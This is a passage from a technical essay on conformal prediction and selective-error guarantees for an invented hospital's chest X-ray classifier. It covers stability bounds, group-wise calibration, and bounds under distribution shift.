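3. The value of *t*′ doesn't depend on the order of the 1,000 scans. By exchangeability, the new scan is equally likely to be any of them, and at most 10 are accepted and wrong at *t*′. The probability that the new scan is one of these is at most 1%.

The method is only slightly conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if cases are independent and the loss has zero probability of jumping at any fixed threshold, the expected loss is at least α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.8% here. For joint error, the expected loss is exactly 1% if the scores have no ties and the sample contains at least 10 errors.

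### Joint error is the wrong target for the hospital

The hospital wants at most 1% errors among cleared scans, but a 1% joint error doesn't ensure that. At 70% acceptance, the selective error can be as high as 1%/0.7, or about 1.43%.

In the invented table, the joint error is 0.42% at a threshold of 0.98 and 1.58% at 0.95. If the errors are spread evenly between these two thresholds, a joint error of 1% corresponds to 100 errors among 7,450 cleared scans, a selective error of 1.34%. The hospital's guarantee would be valid, but its selective error would be about a third above its target.

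A simple remedy is to lower the joint target. If the acceptance rate is sure to be at least 70%, a joint error of 0.7% implies a selective error of at most 1%. With 999 scans, this allows 6 accepted errors instead of 9. The hospital can check the acceptance rate on as many scans as it likes, because this requires no labels. However, it must choose a minimum acceptance rate in advance, and if it accepts more than that, the joint target is stricter than necessary.

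### Why selective error needs a different argument

Selective error can rise as the threshold rises. Suppose the system clears 1,000 scans with 3 errors, and a stricter threshold removes 500 scans that were all correct. The selective error then rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. This happens when some of the classifier's mistakes are among its most confident predictions.

Conformal risk control fails even if the true selective error falls steadily, as it does in the invented table, because the proof requires the loss on every single case to fall. To express selective error as an average loss, one uses a shifted loss: 1 for an accepted error, 0 for an accepted correct output, and α for a deferred case. Its average is

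$$\Pr(\text{accepted and wrong}) - \alpha \Pr(\text{accepted}) + \alpha,$$

which is at most α exactly when the selective error is at most α. But when the threshold rises past a scan that the system had correctly cleared, the loss on that scan goes up from 0 to α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the loss is not monotone, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Their general fix is to replace each loss with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. This does not help with selective error, because every correct output is deferred at some stricter threshold, which makes its replacement loss α. The average replacement loss therefore cannot fall below α, and after adding *B* the method always defers every case.

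Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse the counterexample behind this failure. Suppose every threshold but the strictest has a true loss of 2%, the target is 1%, and the losses at different thresholds are independent. With 999 calibration cases, each bad threshold has about a 0.47% chance of passing by luck. With 100 such thresholds, at least one passes in 38% of calibration samples, and the expected loss is 0.75%, still within the target. With 500, the expected loss rises to 1.8%, which exceeds the target. This example is unusually harsh because real thresholds are far from independent, since neighbouring ones accept mostly the same cases.

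Aldirawi and colleagues prove that, for independent calibration cases and any bounded loss, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most an amount that grows with the square root of log(*m*)/*n*, where *m* is the number of thresholds and *n* is the number of calibration cases. They also prove that no better rate is possible for this selection rule in general. With 1,000 cases and 100 thresholds, the permitted excess is 5.6 percentage points, which makes a 1% target meaningless. With 100,000 cases, it is still 0.56 points.

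*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) instead first selects the confident cases, then controls the risk of prediction sets for those cases. With chest X-rays, some of the selected scans would still have both answers in their prediction set, and the hospital would have to defer those too.

### The stability result of February 2026

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, by Anastasios Angelopoulos, replaces the requirement that the loss be monotone with a condition on the algorithm that picks the threshold. The condition compares two average losses over *n* + 1 cases. The first is the average when the loss on each case is computed at the threshold the algorithm picks from the other *n*. The second is the average when every loss is computed at the single threshold the algorithm picks from all *n* + 1 cases. The algorithm is β-stable if the first average exceeds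 the second by at most β in expectation.

By exchangeability, the first average has the same expectation as the loss on a new case. If the threshold chosen from all *n* + 1 cases keeps its average loss at or below α, the expected loss on a new case is at most α + β. For losses that can only fall, the usual formula has β = 0, which gives ordinary conformal risk control.

For selective error, the algorithm picks the loosest threshold at which the observed selective error is at most α. The paper proves that this is stable with

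$$\beta = \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

With the cases sorted by score, *K* is the largest number of places the chosen threshold can move when one case is removed. *K* is small if the running error rate along the sorted list crosses the target once and quickly, and large if the rate stays near the target over a long stretch, because adding or removing one case can then move the threshold far.

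For the invented hospital, the formula gives a poor bound. Near the point where its selective error reaches 1%, about one scan in eight is abnormal. Removing one error from the sample lets the rule accept one more error, which moves the threshold by about eight places. With *K* at 8 and 999 calibration scans, β is 1.6 percentage points, which exceeds the 1% target. The paper acknowledges that its bounds may not be tight, and the true β is probably much smaller.

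In the experiments, Angelopoulos therefore estimates β directly from its definition by the bootstrap, drawing artificial samples with replacement from the calibration sample. On ImageNet, with the ResNet-152 network, 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimate was 0.006. Over 100 resamplings, the uncorrected rule had an accuracy just below 90%, and a rule that lowered the target error by the estimated β had an accuracy just above 90%. Angelopoulos concludes that the uncorrected rule is essentially safe in this example. That is reasonable for a 10% error target, but at a 1% target the same β would be more than half of the allowed error. The paper also leaves open whether the bootstrap estimate is reliable, so a result that uses the estimated β is not a proven finite-sample guarantee.

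#### A missing division

There also appears to be a mistake in the step from the shifted loss back to selective error. Stability shows that the expected shifted loss is at most α + β. Writing this out and subtracting α from both sides gives

$$\Pr(\text{accepted and wrong}) \le \alpha \Pr(\text{accepted}) + \beta,$$

and dividing by the probability of acceptance gives

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) \le \alpha + \frac{\beta}{\Pr(\text{accepted})}.$$

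In the version dated 24 February 2026, Corollary 3 gives the last term as β, without dividing it by the acceptance rate. The division would increase a slack of 0.6 percentage points to 0.86 at 70% acceptance and to 6 at 10% acceptance. The corollary may still be true as stated, because the formula for β is so loose, but it doesn't follow from the argument given.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) describes the stability result as a result about expected loss over all cases, not selective error. The paper treats selective error as a ratio from the start and proves a high-probability bound for it, along with a lower bound on the acceptance rate. The method requires a minimum acceptance rate, and its safety margin grows with one over the square root of that minimum. With a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, the margin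 grows with one over the minimum. At a minimum of 10%, these factors are 3.2 and 10. The improvement matters mainly for graded losses, such as the share of an image that a network labels wrongly. For right-or-wrong errors, the exact binomial bound on the accepted cases already avoids the larger factor. The gains also depend on the task, and a simpler bound did better on ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes.

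### How much coverage varies between calibration samples

For split conformal prediction, the distribution of true coverage across calibration samples is known exactly if the draws are independent, a stronger condition than exchangeability. If there are no ties, the share of the population with lower strangeness than a calibration case is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage is this share for the 990th of 999 cases, ordered from least to most strange. It therefore has the distribution of the 990th smallest of 999 independent uniform draws, which is a Beta distribution with parameters 990 and 10. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the result to Vovk in 2012. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general form, with parameters (1 − α)(*n* + 1) and α(*n* + 1) and variance α(1 − α)/(*n*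 + 2).

With 999 calibration cases and a 1% target, the failure rate has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points across calibration samples. It lies between 0.54% and 1.57% for 90% of samples. It exceeds 1% for 46% of samples, 1.5% for 7%, and 2% for about 0.5%. With 9,999 cases, the top of the 90% range falls to 1.17%.

The joint error of a threshold set by conformal risk control varies in the same way, because the threshold again sits at a fixed rank, this time among the scores of the wrong outputs. The hospital can therefore easily turn the average guarantee into a high-probability bound by permitting fewer accepted errors until the chance of exceeding 1% is small enough. This bound needs no correction for choosing among thresholds, because the Beta distribution already describes the joint error of the threshold that the rule picks.

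| Rule with 999 calibration scans | Accepted errors permitted | Average joint error | Samples with joint error above 1% | Scans cleared per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee at 1% | 9 | 1.0% | 46% | about 7,450 |
| High-probability bound at 1%, δ = 0.05 | 4 | 0.5% | 3% | about 7,060 |

The last column again assumes that errors are spread evenly between the thresholds in the invented table. Under the stronger guarantee, a radiologist at this hospital reads about 390 more scans in every 10,000. With 9,999 calibration scans, the two rules are much closer, permitting 99 and 83 errors.

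*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) applies the same idea to predicting which states a dynamical system can reach. It uses the Beta distribution to calculate how many calibration cases are needed for a chosen confidence, instead of relying on average coverage.

Experiments show the same spread. When Angelopoulos and colleagues limited the share of missed tumour pixels to 10% on average, using 1,000 calibration images, the mean over 1,000 random splits was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. Part of this spread came from measuring the results on a finite test set of 781 images. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the distribution of coverage measured on a finite test set, which includes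 chance variation in both the calibration and test samples. For a hospital with 999 calibration scans and 1,000 test scans, the standard deviation of the measured failure rate is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.31 from calibration alone. A hospital that finds 1.8% failures in such a test therefore cannot tell whether its calibration sample or its test sample was unlucky.

The spread also limits the accuracy of an estimate proposed by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues. Their formula gives the error rate among single answers without any labels, from the numbers of empty sets and single-answer sets. In the example with 7,700 single answers, the estimate is 1.3%. But the formula assumes that the sets miss the true answer for exactly 1% of scans. If the actual rate is between 0.54% and 1.57%, the error rate among single answers is between 0.7% and 2.0%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues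 criticise earlier work for ignoring the difference between the assumed and actual rates, and say that the correct statement for a system calibrated once needs two parameters, an error rate and a confidence.

The stability result for selective error limits only the mean and gives no such distribution. If we know only that the mean is at most 1% and that the acceptance rate is about the same for every calibration sample, up to a fifth of samples could have a selective error of 5% or more.

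### A device calibrated once and used for years

A device that is calibrated once keeps a single draw from this distribution. If the hospital's joint error is 1.57% instead of 1%, the device clears 157 abnormal scans in every 10,000 scans instead of 100, and this continues until someone recalibrates it. More patients don't average out the excess, because the same threshold applies to all of them. The high-probability bound is the better choice for such a device, since it concerns the threshold actually in use.

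A national regulator can rely on an average guarantee only if many hospitals calibrate on separate samples. If a manufacturer calibrates once and ships the same threshold to 200 hospitals, an unlucky calibration sample raises the error at all of them.

Frequent recalibration makes the average guarantee more useful. A hospital that calibrates on 999 fresh scans every quarter draws 40 samples in ten years, which reduces the standard deviation of its average failure rate over that period to about 0.05 percentage points. The original online form of conformal prediction adds each case to the sample as soon as its true label is known. With random tie-breaking, its failures are then independent and each has a probability of exactly ε, so the long-run failure rate converges to ε. But the hospital would need a radiologist to read every scan it clears to get reliable labels. Hallberg Szabadváry and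 colleagues likewise argue that it makes little sense to predict labels that one is about to see anyway.

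## Why an average bound can hide a dangerous group of cases

At a threshold of 0.98, the hospital clears 7,000 scans, so its 1% target allows 70 errors. Suppose 350 of these scans (5%) come from a portable machine used at the bedsides of patients too ill to move, and 35 of those 350 scans are abnormal, an error rate of 10%. If the other 6,650 scans also contain 35 errors, a rate of 0.53%, the hospital meets its target exactly. More calibration data would only make the estimate of the overall rate more precise, so it would not reveal the problem.

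The scans just above the threshold can be as bad. If the hospital lowered its threshold until the selective error reached 1%, it would clear about 235 more scans, assuming as before that errors are spread evenly. About one in eight of those additional scans would be abnormal, yet the average error would still meet the 1% target.

### Marginal and conditional guarantees

The statistical guarantees described so far are marginal, meaning they average over every kind of case the system meets. A conditional guarantee holds for one kind of case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Predictions that are right for 95% of all patients could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients.

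The strongest conditional guarantee would hold for each individual input *x*. For a prediction set *C*, this means

$$\Pr\big[\,Y \in C(X) \;\big|\; X = x\,\big] \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x.$$

No useful method can guarantee an error rate of at most α for each individual X-ray without assumptions about the population. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proves that if a method meets this guarantee in every possible population, then for almost any input that never exactly repeats, the prediction set must include each possible answer with probability at least 1 − α. If α is 1%, the set for almost any such X-ray must include "abnormal" in at least 99% of random draws of the calibration data, so the hospital could clear that scan in at most 1% of them.

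The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a method leaves out "abnormal" half the time for some scans. Take a group of these scans that makes up one in ten million of the population. A calibration sample of 1,000 scans then has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing any of them. Suppose a second population differs only in that every scan in this group is abnormal. The calibration sample almost never contains evidence of the difference, so the method still leaves out "abnormal" about half the time for these scans, and each time it is wrong. The guarantee therefore fails in the second population.

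The argument gives a stronger result for selective error. In the second population, every cleared scan from the collection is an error, however rarely the method clears one, so a rule with at most 1% selective error for each individual input, in every population, could never clear any scan.

There are two ways around this result. If inputs repeat exactly, as with a sensor that has only ten possible readings, the system can calibrate separately for each one. The other way is to make assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several relaxations, including a method by Zhang and Candès that achieves approximate conditional coverage if the scores follow a mixture distribution. Other methods assume that similar inputs have similar distributions of answers. That assumption would be hard to defend for X-rays, where a small tumour may change only a few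 pixels.

### Guaranteeing every large group is nearly as hard

A hospital might settle for a guarantee that covers every group above a certain size, such as 5% of patients. A low enough overall error trivially provides one. If the overall error is at most 0.05%, a group that makes up 5% of cases has an error of at most 1%, even if all the errors fall in that group. But the invented classifier has a selective error of 0.2% even at a threshold of 0.999, four times the 0.05% limit.

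Barber and colleagues prove that one can do essentially no better. Their theorem is about the width of prediction intervals for a numerical outcome, but a similar difficulty is easy to see with a fixed threshold on X-rays. If the bound must hold for every possible group, one such group consists of all the wrongly cleared scans plus enough correct ones to make up 5% of all scans. Keeping the error in that group below 1% requires an overall error below 0.05%.

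Useful guarantees become possible when the groups come from a restricted class. Barber and colleagues measure how rich a class is by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the groups can divide in every possible way. Using slightly stronger versions of both the dimension and the guarantee, they prove that with *n* calibration cases, a dimension of 2*n* + 2 or more generally leaves only the trivial solution. If the dimension is small compared with *n* times the minimum group size, a modified form of split conformal prediction can give intervals of nearly the best possible width.

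For example, each group might consist of all patients within some distance of a given patient. If *d* numbers describe each patient, the class of all such groups has a VC dimension of *d* + 1. That is 6 for five measurements such as age and weight, but 1,000,001 for the raw pixels of a 1,000 by 1,000 image. Even 400,000 calibration scans would then be too few to give a hospital a guarantee over scans that look like a given one.

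### Separate bounds for groups named in advance

The simplest solution is to list the groups beforehand and calibrate each one separately. Vovk proves that this works for split conformal prediction if each new case is compared only with calibration cases in its own group. The group can depend on the true answer. In an experiment on spam filtering with a 5% error target, ordinary calibration gave average error rates of 3.6% for legitimate email and 9.1% for spam. Calibrating the two separately brought both to about 5%.

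For a 1% target, this method needs at least 99 calibration scans per group, or 1,980 for 20 groups. If a group has fewer than 99, every prediction set for that group contains both answers. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 cases, but even 100 is very few for a device that is calibrated only once. With 99 scans in a group, the true failure rate exceeds 3% for about 5% of calibration samples, so among 20 groups, about one on average would have a failure rate above 3%.

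High-probability bounds on selective error need much more data. To make all 20 bounds hold at once with 95% probability, the hospital can divide δ = 0.05 by 20 and use the result to compute a Clopper-Pearson bound for each group.

| | One overall bound | 20 group bounds |
|---|---|---|
| δ for each bound | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Cleared scans needed if none is an error | 299 | 597 per group, 11,940 in all |
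| Cleared scans for a better than 90% chance that a given bound passes, if the true error is 0.6% | 5,000 | 9,000 per group, 180,000 in all |

For a 90% chance that all 20 groups pass, each needs about 15,000 cleared scans. Adding groups increases the total mainly because each group needs its own scans, while the correction for testing more groups adds relatively few. If no errors are found, doubling the list to 40 groups raises the minimum per group only from 597 to 666, but it raises the minimum total from 11,940 to 26,640.

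Rare groups require the most scans if the hospital samples at random. To get 597 cleared scans from a group that makes up 1% of cleared scans, it would need about 59,700 cleared scans in all. It can instead collect extra scans from the rare group, since each bound only requires independent draws within its own group. But it has to fix the list of groups before looking at the calibration labels, just as it does with a list of thresholds.

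### Overlapping groups and score bands

Patients belong to more than one group (an 80-year-old woman with a bedside scan belongs to at least three), and calibrating separately for every combination would soon leave too little data for each. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups by replacing the single conformal cut-off with a sum of adjustments, one for each group the patient belongs to. They fit the adjustments by quantile regression and include the new scan in the fit, with a trial value for its unknown strangeness. Because the fit treats the new scan like the calibration scans, the coverage it achieves within each group carries over to new cases.

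For independent cases, coverage in every listed group is at least 1 − α. If the strangeness values also have a continuous distribution, it is at most

$$1-\alpha+\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,\Pr(X \in G)}.$$

This upper limit shows how overcautious the method can become. With 20 groups, 9,999 calibration scans and a group that makes up 5% of patients, the last term is 4 percentage points. For a coverage target of 99%, the limit is then 103%, above the maximum possible coverage, so the method might defer nearly everyone in the group. A randomised version avoids this by making coverage exactly 99%.

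The guarantee holds on average over calibration samples. It covers prediction sets rather than cleared scans, so the error rate among a group's cleared scans can still exceed 1%. Gibbs and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one by Jung and colleagues, which has a high-probability guarantee but an error term that shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size. In simulations, the earlier method's coverage fell noticeably short of the target when there was one group for every 10 or 20 calibration cases.

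Groups can also be bands of the confidence score, which helps with the cases just above the threshold. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, divide the scores into *K* bands and compute a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for the accuracy in each, allowing each interval a failure probability of δ/*K*. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", learning theory's term for a high-probability guarantee.) All the intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, however badly calibrated the original scores are.

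Suppose the hospital has 10,000 calibration scans whose results match the invented table, and uses the table's thresholds to make six bands. With δ = 0.05, the error rate for scans scoring between 0.98 and 0.99 is between 0.7% and 2.3%. The upper limit is 1.2% for scores from 0.99 to 0.999, and 0.5% for scores above 0.999. If the hospital allows at most 1% errors in any band it clears, it can clear only the top band, and its acceptance rate drops from 70% to 30%. Each bound still applies to the average error rate over all patients in the band, so it could hide a high error rate on the bedside scans.

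### When a higher threshold makes a group worse

A hospital that found errors in 10% of its cleared bedside scans would probably raise the threshold. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which this never reduces accuracy. For any two thresholds, the cases between them must be no more accurate on average than the cases above the higher one. The proof is simple, because the accuracy above the lower threshold is a weighted average of these two accuracies. Doku calls the formal conditions straightforward, and the theorem comes close to restating the question. Its practical use is as a check on labelled data. It doesn't provide a way to know in advance whether a score meets the condition, or show that any threshold will reach a target.

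The hospital would have to run that check on each group, because the condition can hold overall but fail for bedside scans. The split below is invented, but the totals match the original table.

| | Errors among scans cleared at 0.98 | Errors among scans cleared at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside scans | 35 of 350 (10%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Other scans | 7 of 6,650 (0.11%) | 4 of 5,400 (0.07%) |
| All scans | 42 of 7,000 (0.6%) | 22 of 5,500 (0.4%) |

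The higher threshold reduces the number of bedside patients with a wrong report from 35 to 18. But it also makes a normal report for a bedside patient less trustworthy, even though the overall figures improve.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this kind of effect in real data. It tested standard networks on five datasets, including one for detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in 156,848 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat pleural effusion with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube or other device. These patients matter most because their illness may be undiagnosed and untreated.

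Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks deferred more cases, but accuracy on the worst group did not reliably rise. It fell on the dataset of hair colour in celebrity photographs, and on three others, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as the networks went from accepting all cases to accepting half, but accuracy on the second-worst group rose more, from 77% to 95%.

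Jones and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of margins. An output's margin is its confidence score if the output is correct, and the negative of that score if it is wrong. If the distribution is symmetric and meets a mild condition on its shape, as a bell curve does, raising the threshold improves accuracy when the network is right on more than half of all cases and reduces it when the network is right on less than half. A network can easily be right on more than half of cases overall but less than half in one group. The X-ray group doesn't fit this result because its margins were skewed.

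The gaps shrank when Jones and colleagues trained the networks to minimise the loss on the worst group. Accuracy on that group then improved consistently as the networks deferred more cases, though small gaps remained on the X-rays and one other dataset. This training requires group labels. The networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the gaps may differ in size in current systems, but the margin explanation applies to any classifier with a confidence score.

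Raising the threshold can also increase the average error over all the predictions that remain. Doku tested a system that predicts film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the confidence score. Dropping the 10% of predictions with the lowest scores reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% increased it to 1.035. Doku attributes this to changes in taste, which a count of past ratings does not measure. In contrast, when a model sorted 10,000 hospital cases into care pathways, accuracy rose steadily with the score, from 23% in the lowest of five score bands to 94% in the highest.

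### Hazards that nobody listed

Group-wise bounds cover only the groups that someone has listed, and accidents often come from cases that nobody thought to list. The lung mass that the tool in the Dutch study missed may have been such a case, and collecting more calibration data would not have added it to the list.

Safety engineers can reply that hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, already gives them a way to draw up such lists. For the X-ray classifier, it might list bedside scans, badly positioned patients, children, and images with a chest tube. The group that Jones and colleagues studied came from this kind of knowledge about how doctors treat an illness and what a network might learn from the treatment.

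Some hazards are impossible to recognise while the system is running. For example, nobody knows whether a scan shows a tumour until someone reads it. The hospital can still bound the error rate on scans with tumours, because Vovk's categories may depend on the true answer. If the hospital collects 299 independent scans with tumours and the system clears none of them at a threshold fixed in advance, the hospital can be 95% confident that the system clears at most 1% of such scans.

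Even if nobody listed a group, its error rate is at most the overall bound divided by the group's share of cleared scans. With the hospital's bound of 0.77%, a group that makes up 20% of cleared scans can have an error rate of at most 3.9%, and one that makes up 5% can have at most 15.4%. If a group makes up less than 0.77% of cleared scans, the system could be wrong on every scan in that group. A complete list therefore matters most for rare groups, which are also the hardest to think of and have the fewest scans for calibration.

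## When the cases in use differ from the calibration sample

All the bounds so far, including those for named groups, apply to the population that supplied the calibration sample. That population can change when hospitals buy new X-ray machines, infections come and go, or referral rules change. A system can also change its own inputs, as a controller does when it steers a car. After such a distribution shift, the bounds still apply to the old population rather than to the cases the system now receives.

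### How fast the bound fails

Suppose a system accepts 70% of its cases and is wrong on 1% of those. The cases then shift, so that another 2% of all cases are accepted and wrong instead of accepted and right.

| Outcome | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 30% | 30% |
| Accepted and right | 69.3% | 67.3% |
| Accepted and wrong | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The selective error rises from 0.7/70, or 1%, to 2.7/70, or 3.9%. A shift that affects one case in fifty has almost quadrupled it.

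Statisticians measure the size of a shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the table it is 2%. If the distance is *d*, the joint error can rise by at most *d*. The selective error rises most when all the new errors replace correct accepted outputs, because the acceptance rate then stays the same. This gives

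$$\text{new selective error} \le \text{old selective error} + \frac{d}{\text{old acceptance rate}}.$$

At 70% acceptance, each 1% of shift can add 1.4 percentage points to the selective error. At 10% acceptance, it can add 10 points.

The hospital might see no sign of such a shift. If a new infection leaves faint marks that the classifier ignores, the acceptance rate and the distribution of scores could stay the same while errors among cleared scans rise.

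### Reweighting the calibration sample

Some shifts change only the mix of inputs. Suppose 1,000 of every 10,000 scans used to come from the bedside machine, and a new intensive-care ward raises this to 3,000. At a threshold of 0.98, the system cleared 350 of the original 1,000, with 35 errors. If nothing else changes, it now clears 1,050 bedside scans with 105 errors, and about 5,170 other scans with about 5 errors. The selective error rises from 0.6% to 1.8%.

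This is a covariate shift: the inputs have a new distribution, but the probability of each answer given the input is the same as before. The hospital can correct for it without new labels if it knows the density ratio *w*(*x*), which is how much more common an input has become. Here the ratio is 3 for bedside scans and 0.78 for the others. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use it to weight the calibration cases in split conformal prediction. For a new input *x*, calibration case *i* gets the weight

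$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{w(X_1)+\dots+w(X_n)+w(x)}.$$

The new case gets the remaining weight, and the method treats its strangeness as infinite. The cut-off is the smallest strangeness value with at least 99% of the total weight at or below it. Average coverage in the new population is then at least 99%.

The first price is a smaller effective sample, for which Tibshirani and colleagues give a common rule of thumb:

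$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

When bedside scans go from 10% to 30% of the total, 1,000 calibration scans are about as informative as 690 from the new mix. If bedside scans went from 1% to 30%, that figure would be only about 105. With a 1% target, every bedside scan's prediction set would then contain both answers, because the new scan's own weight would be above 1%. The hospital would have to defer all bedside scans, which is safe but expensive. If a kind of scan never occurred in the calibration population, its ratio is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

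The second drawback is that someone has to know the ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, each described by five numbers. With a 90% target, an artificial shift reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 82.2%. Weighting with the true ratio raised it to 90.8%, and weighting with estimated ratios gave 91.0%. To estimate the ratio, they trained a separate classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. One version sometimes gave a probability of 1, which made the estimated ratio infinite, so they had to cap it. Estimating the ratio is also far easier from five numbers than from the million pixels of an X-ray, where the classifier could rely on any difference between the two sets of images, relevant or not.

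*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* treats label shift in the same way. Under label shift, the proportions of normal and abnormal scans change, but scans of each kind look the same as before. If abnormal scans go from 15% to 25% of the total, the hospital's selective error rises from 0.6% to 1.1%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, doubt that either assumption is realistic in medicine. An epidemic can change how many people have a disease, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms.

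### Worst-case bounds over a set of distributions

A hospital that can't describe the shift might still be willing to assume a limit on its size. It can then require a selective error below 1% in every population within distance *d* of the old one. By the formula above, the largest *d* it can tolerate is the acceptance rate times the gap between the 1% target and the old selective error.

| Threshold | Acceptance rate | Selective error before the shift | Largest tolerable shift |
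|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 70% | 0.6% | 0.28% |
| 0.99 | 55% | 0.4% | 0.33% |
| 0.999 | 30% | 0.2% | 0.24% |

A stricter threshold hardly helps, because it accepts fewer cases and the new errors make up a larger share of them. None of these thresholds can tolerate a shift of even 0.5%.

Conformal prediction has a similar repair. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a method by Cauchois and colleagues that covers any new distribution within an f-divergence of ρ from the old one (f-divergences are a family of distance measures that includes total variation). The method replaces the failure rate α with a stricter one, α<sub>ρ</sub>, chosen so that the failure rate stays within α even after the worst such shift. For total variation, α<sub>ρ</sub> is α − ρ, so with a 1% target, allowing for a 1% shift reduces α<sub>ρ</sub> to zero.

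Other sets of distributions give tighter bounds when errors are rare. Suppose the frequency of each kind of case (an input together with its true answer) rises or falls by a factor of at most *c*. Accepted errors can then grow by a factor of at most *c*, and correct accepted outputs can shrink by at most the same factor, so the selective error grows by a factor of at most *c*². With *c* = 1.25, it rises from 0.6% to at most 0.94%, which still meets the target. But this assumption rules out any new kind of case.

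Someone has to choose *d*, ρ or *c*, and the calibration sample contains no information about them. Gibbs and Candès make this point about the method of Cauchois and colleagues, which uses no data that could show how large the shift is.

### Small changes to each input

Another way to limit a shift is to limit how much it can change each input. Suppose the scans in use are like the calibration scans, except that a slightly different detector has changed each pixel by at most a small amount, without changing the true answer. Let *x* be the scan as the old detector would have recorded it, and *x*′ the one the system receives. The system computes a single lower limit on the scores of all images within the allowed distance of *x*′, and clears the scan only if this limit is above the threshold. Since *x* is one of those images, its score is also above the threshold. Each wrongly cleared *x*′ therefore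 comes from an *x* that the ordinary rule would also have wrongly cleared, so the joint error is no higher than that of the ordinary rule with the old detector.

A network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole set of inputs, can supply the lower limit. The hospital can run the verifier on the calibration sample instead of on every patient. For each abnormal calibration scan, the verifier computes an upper limit on the score of any altered version. With 999 calibration scans, the hospital chooses a threshold that at most 9 of these upper limits exceed. The rank argument behind conformal risk control then gives an average joint error of at most 1% on altered scans, and the system can use its ordinary score for new patients.

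Under the first approach, the invented hospital's system would clear fewer scans. A score of 0.98 corresponds to a gap of 3.9 between the network's two raw outputs, and 0.99 to a gap of 4.6. If the verifier shows that the allowed changes can move the gap by at most 0.7, the system must in effect require a score of 0.99 to be sure of 0.98. It then clears 55% of unaltered scans instead of 70%. The joint error on altered scans is at most 0.42%. If the system also clears 55% of altered scans, their selective error is at most 0.76%. Verifiers often compute limits wider than the true range of scores, which leads to more deferrals.

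Many real shifts can't be described by a limit on how much each pixel changes. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, give the example of snow on a street sign. They train a second network to generate altered versions of an image, with settings that control changes such as fog, brightness or blur. A verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the correct answer for every setting within a given range. They tested this on handwritten digits and small photographs. As they acknowledge, the proof is only as good as the generating network. If that network's fog is unrealistic, the proof doesn't guarantee correct answers in real fog.

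### Giving old cases less weight

If the population drifts slowly, recent cases are a better guide than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, weight calibration cases by how far they trust them, without needing a density ratio. Let *Z* be the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and *Z*<sup>i</sup> the same sequence with the new case and case *i* swapped. With weights *w*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, the method loses at most

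$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i)}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

of its coverage. For exchangeable data, the swap makes no difference to the distribution and the loss is zero. So unlike reweighting with a wrong density ratio, these weights do no harm to the guarantee when there has been no shift.

A common choice is to multiply a case's weight by a factor ρ, slightly below 1, for each step into the past. If the cases are independent and the distribution moves by at most ε per case, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With a 1% target, ρ must be above 0.99, because otherwise the new case's own weight exceeds 1% and every set contains both answers. With ρ = 0.999, the hospital can guarantee a loss below half a percentage point only if the population changes by at most 2.5% over 10,000 scans. After a sudden change, the loss is at most ρ<sup>k</sup>, where *k* is the number of labelled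 cases since then. The hospital needs about 5,300 labelled scans from the new machine to bring this bound below half a percentage point.

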